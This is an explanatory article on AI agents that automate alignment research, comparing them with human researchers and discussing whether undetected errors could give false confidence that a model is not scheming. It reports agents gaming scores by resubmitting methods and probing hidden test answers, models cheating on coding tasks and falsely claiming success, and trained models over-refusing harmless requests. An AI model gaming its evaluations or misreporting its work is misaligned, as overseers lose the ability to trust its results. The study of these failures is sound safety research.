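| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | New dataset with false assumptions |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Unseen type of disguise |
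| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | New scenes and occupations |
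| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Questions on a different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing the task | Text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Four other agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five AARs then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each AAR chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to a monitoring model, which rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the AAR trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and all five AARs could see it before choosing what to try next.

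A method's score is based on how much it closes the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model resists 60 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. For two benchmarks, that is the square root of the product of the two results, so closing 64 per cent of the gap on one and 36 per cent on the other gives 48 per cent. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its whole score is zero.

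For the human side of the comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the target model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

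The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But on three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

### One attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their results and try again. They also warn that the AAR figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

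The AARs could have won largely because they made more attempts. There were about four human ideas per failure. If those ideas and the 150 AAR methods came from the same range of quality, an AAR would still get the top score about 97 per cent of the time, and the AARs would win all seven contests about 82 per cent of the time. The AARs' later methods built on earlier ones, so the attempts were not really independent. Even so, seven wins out of seven are weak evidence that a typical AAR idea is better than a typical human one.

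Some human ideas may also have scored zero because their settings weren't tuned. The people who proposed them could leave the settings to whoever implemented the ideas, and one poor setting can push a benchmark score below its starting point. The agents could correct such a mistake in their next attempt.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents develop human ideas, which had not received follow-up work before. They started 30 AAR runs, each from one human idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the result also suggests that human ideas were no worse as starting points, although the agents could abandon an idea after giving it a fair try.

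For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method shared the same core idea. A small model may correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, then name Sydney if the user offers a $200 tip for an answer they like. Both methods use the model's own honest answers as training examples, so that it gives the same answer with or without such pressure. The AAR added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones.

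The agents' methods were also not clearly more novel than the human ideas, unlike the AI ideas in the first prompting trial. Language models rated the novelty of the winning AAR methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The agents tended to repeat one approach, and 98 per cent of their sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

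The agents can clearly keep trying ideas at low cost. Five AARs working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use, before GPU time. A single human idea could cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. For a problem with a good automatic score, 150 attempts may be worth more than one well-considered idea, even if humans have better ideas on average.

### Why these ten failures

The topics again suited quick experiments. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, and cited the existence of public benchmarks as a reason for working on them. They contrasted these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which have no such benchmarks.

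The researchers also selected benchmarks and target models for speed and room to improve. A benchmark, or a faithful substitute for it, had to run within about 30 minutes, and the untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. Among the models that qualified, they picked the one with the most room to improve. Training all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would take only about 800 GPU-hours.

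These conditions are sensible for an experiment and similar to those in the machine-run studies of model training. They exclude failures that nobody has described yet and those that appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on the second kind, because each attempt could require a long and expensive run.

### Tests beyond the benchmarks

An agent that tries 150 methods may find one that raises benchmark scores without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues checked for this in several ways. On tests withheld from the agents, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers deliberately chose tests of the same underlying behaviour, and for power seeking and privacy they used another part of a benchmark the agents were already working on. Good results therefore show that a fix works in new but similar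 situations.

That success depended on using several benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. The same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent. People chose the full set of benchmarks after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and much of the agents' success depended on that choice.

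The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the worst response from 1 to 10. The AAR methods made the models safer on almost every failure, but by amounts that varied a good deal, as two of the three-turn audits show.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
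| Method near the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For both failures, the winning method did about as well in the audit as one from the middle of the ranking. The agents' last improvements on the benchmarks may therefore have added little safety. Two failures and a few methods are too few to show whether this is a general pattern.

The check on general abilities also had a weakness, because it could reliably catch only losses of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. This let the winning methods pass even though they made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

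The fixes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals, but these were still small by current standards. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week working on ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 do the same in a model with 72 billion. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger.

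Each of these 24 agents had eight GPUs, so each run reserved about 16,000 GPU-hours. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that was 47 GPU-hours per submitted method, compared with half an hour of training in the main experiment. Alignment research on larger models can therefore need a lot of compute, even when its results can be measured. The agents were also trying to improve the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Many of their higher-scoring methods made the 32-billion-parameter model refuse too many harmless requests, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

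The last check was the closest to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it reached a Petri alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, so the agent's work does not account for the whole 65 per cent. Petri was again used for both the target and the final score. It covered only the ten chosen failures, so a model could match the released version on those and still be less safe in other ways.

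These checks make it unlikely that the agents merely memorised benchmarks. They don't strengthen the comparison with people, because the runs on the larger models and the early Claude model had no human group to compare against.

### A human arm in weak-to-strong research

Some researchers have turned part of scalable oversight into a measurable task. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model takes the place of human supervisors in training a stronger one. Researchers then measure how much of its ability the strong model shows when the weak model makes many mistakes.

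Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Their score, the performance gap recovered, is

(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the trained model reaches 75 per cent, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

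Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. This human baseline is much weaker than the one in the later study by Chen and colleagues. The two people did not have to invent any methods, and one team of two can't represent alignment researchers in general.

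| Evidence | AI model | Human side | AI side | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety ideas in the first prompting trial | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 written ideas | 5 written ideas | Experts |
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 published methods, tuned by two authors | Nine agents, 800 hours in total | Performance gap recovered |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 ideas, one attempt each | About 150 methods per failure | Safety benchmarks |

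The models differ along with the tasks and the human arms, so the table can't show whether newer models have better alignment ideas.

The agents developed their methods on judgements of chat responses, and their results carried over only partly to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect the cause was their way of extracting the model's preferences, and they had tried only one simple version.

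Wen and colleagues call the problem "outcome-gradable", and Anthropic describes it as "unusually well-suited to automation". Both human groups outside the prompting trials therefore worked on problems where a program can score the results. Neither group's work included conceptual ideas, such as a new definition of deception or an argument about when a training method would stop working, so the results can't show whether AI or human researchers are better at those.

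### How undetected errors could produce false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the parts of alignment research that these experiments leave out. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to help show that the next one is safe. Their argument applies even if the agents are honestly trying to do good research.

The company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. Giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm would be an unsafe way to find out, so the company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model. Deciding how much that evidence proves is a hard-to-supervise task.

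Human approval is also a poor way to train agents for such decisions. If agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents may also produce so many papers that people check each one less carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

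Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its model is scheming, then receives ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the results are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is a hundred times higher than if the papers were independent. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions.

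In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not find their mistakes in time, because the first clear sign of one could come after a company has released a dangerous model.

In the prompting trials, reviewers overrated many AI proposals, and the results of the finished experiments showed this. Researchers may not get that correction on a hard-to-supervise question, because they could finish the project and still not know whether they were right.

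### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues accept the danger for hard-to-supervise work but consider their own topics comparatively safe to automate. They test each fix on benchmarks chosen in advance, so an agent can't succeed just by persuading a reviewer. This is a good reply for an individual fix but less convincing for a claim that a model is safe overall, because someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover what matters. The agents that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark had an objective score, but their fix still failed elsewhere. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a more sweeping title than the paper, which limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

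Another reply is that people catch AI agents' mistakes. Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to search the agents' work and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). In most of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Wen and colleagues found agents that worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing the effect on the score. The researchers disqualified such entries, and found the agents' methods much quicker to check than to invent.

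These cases show that some errors are easy to find when researchers have the code, the logs and a score, but not how many errors they missed. The weak-to-strong researchers had not predicted the forms of cheating they saw, and the agents kept finding new ones after each fix. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Evidence from open-ended work is mixed. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed when Claude Opus 4.8 drew conclusions that its experiments didn't support, which suggests that reviewers can catch such errors. But those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and few reviewers of new alignment research would have that advantage.

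Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that human research contains errors and that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases. These figures show that models can mislead, but not that their errors are harder to spot than people's. That claim is central to the argument, and they support it more with reasoning than with measurement.

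Researchers could test this argument. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training text, so that the organisers know the right answers but the model doesn't. People and AI agents would both need to work on the same projects, and reviewers who don't know the answers would then look for errors in both sets of papers. If reviewers missed a larger share of the AI errors, that would support the argument. The main result would be the errors that reviewers missed rather than the scores they gave.

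Anthropic published a more ambitious response in April 2026, a month before Bowkis and colleagues made their argument. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents to judge fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. Progress on measurable problems would then help with problems that are harder to measure. The results so far give this plan limited support, since one leading method failed on coding and another brought no clear gain on a commercial model. More experiments of the same kind also would not confirm that a method works on hard-to-supervise tasks, because researchers would need a reliable way to judge the answers, which those tasks lack.
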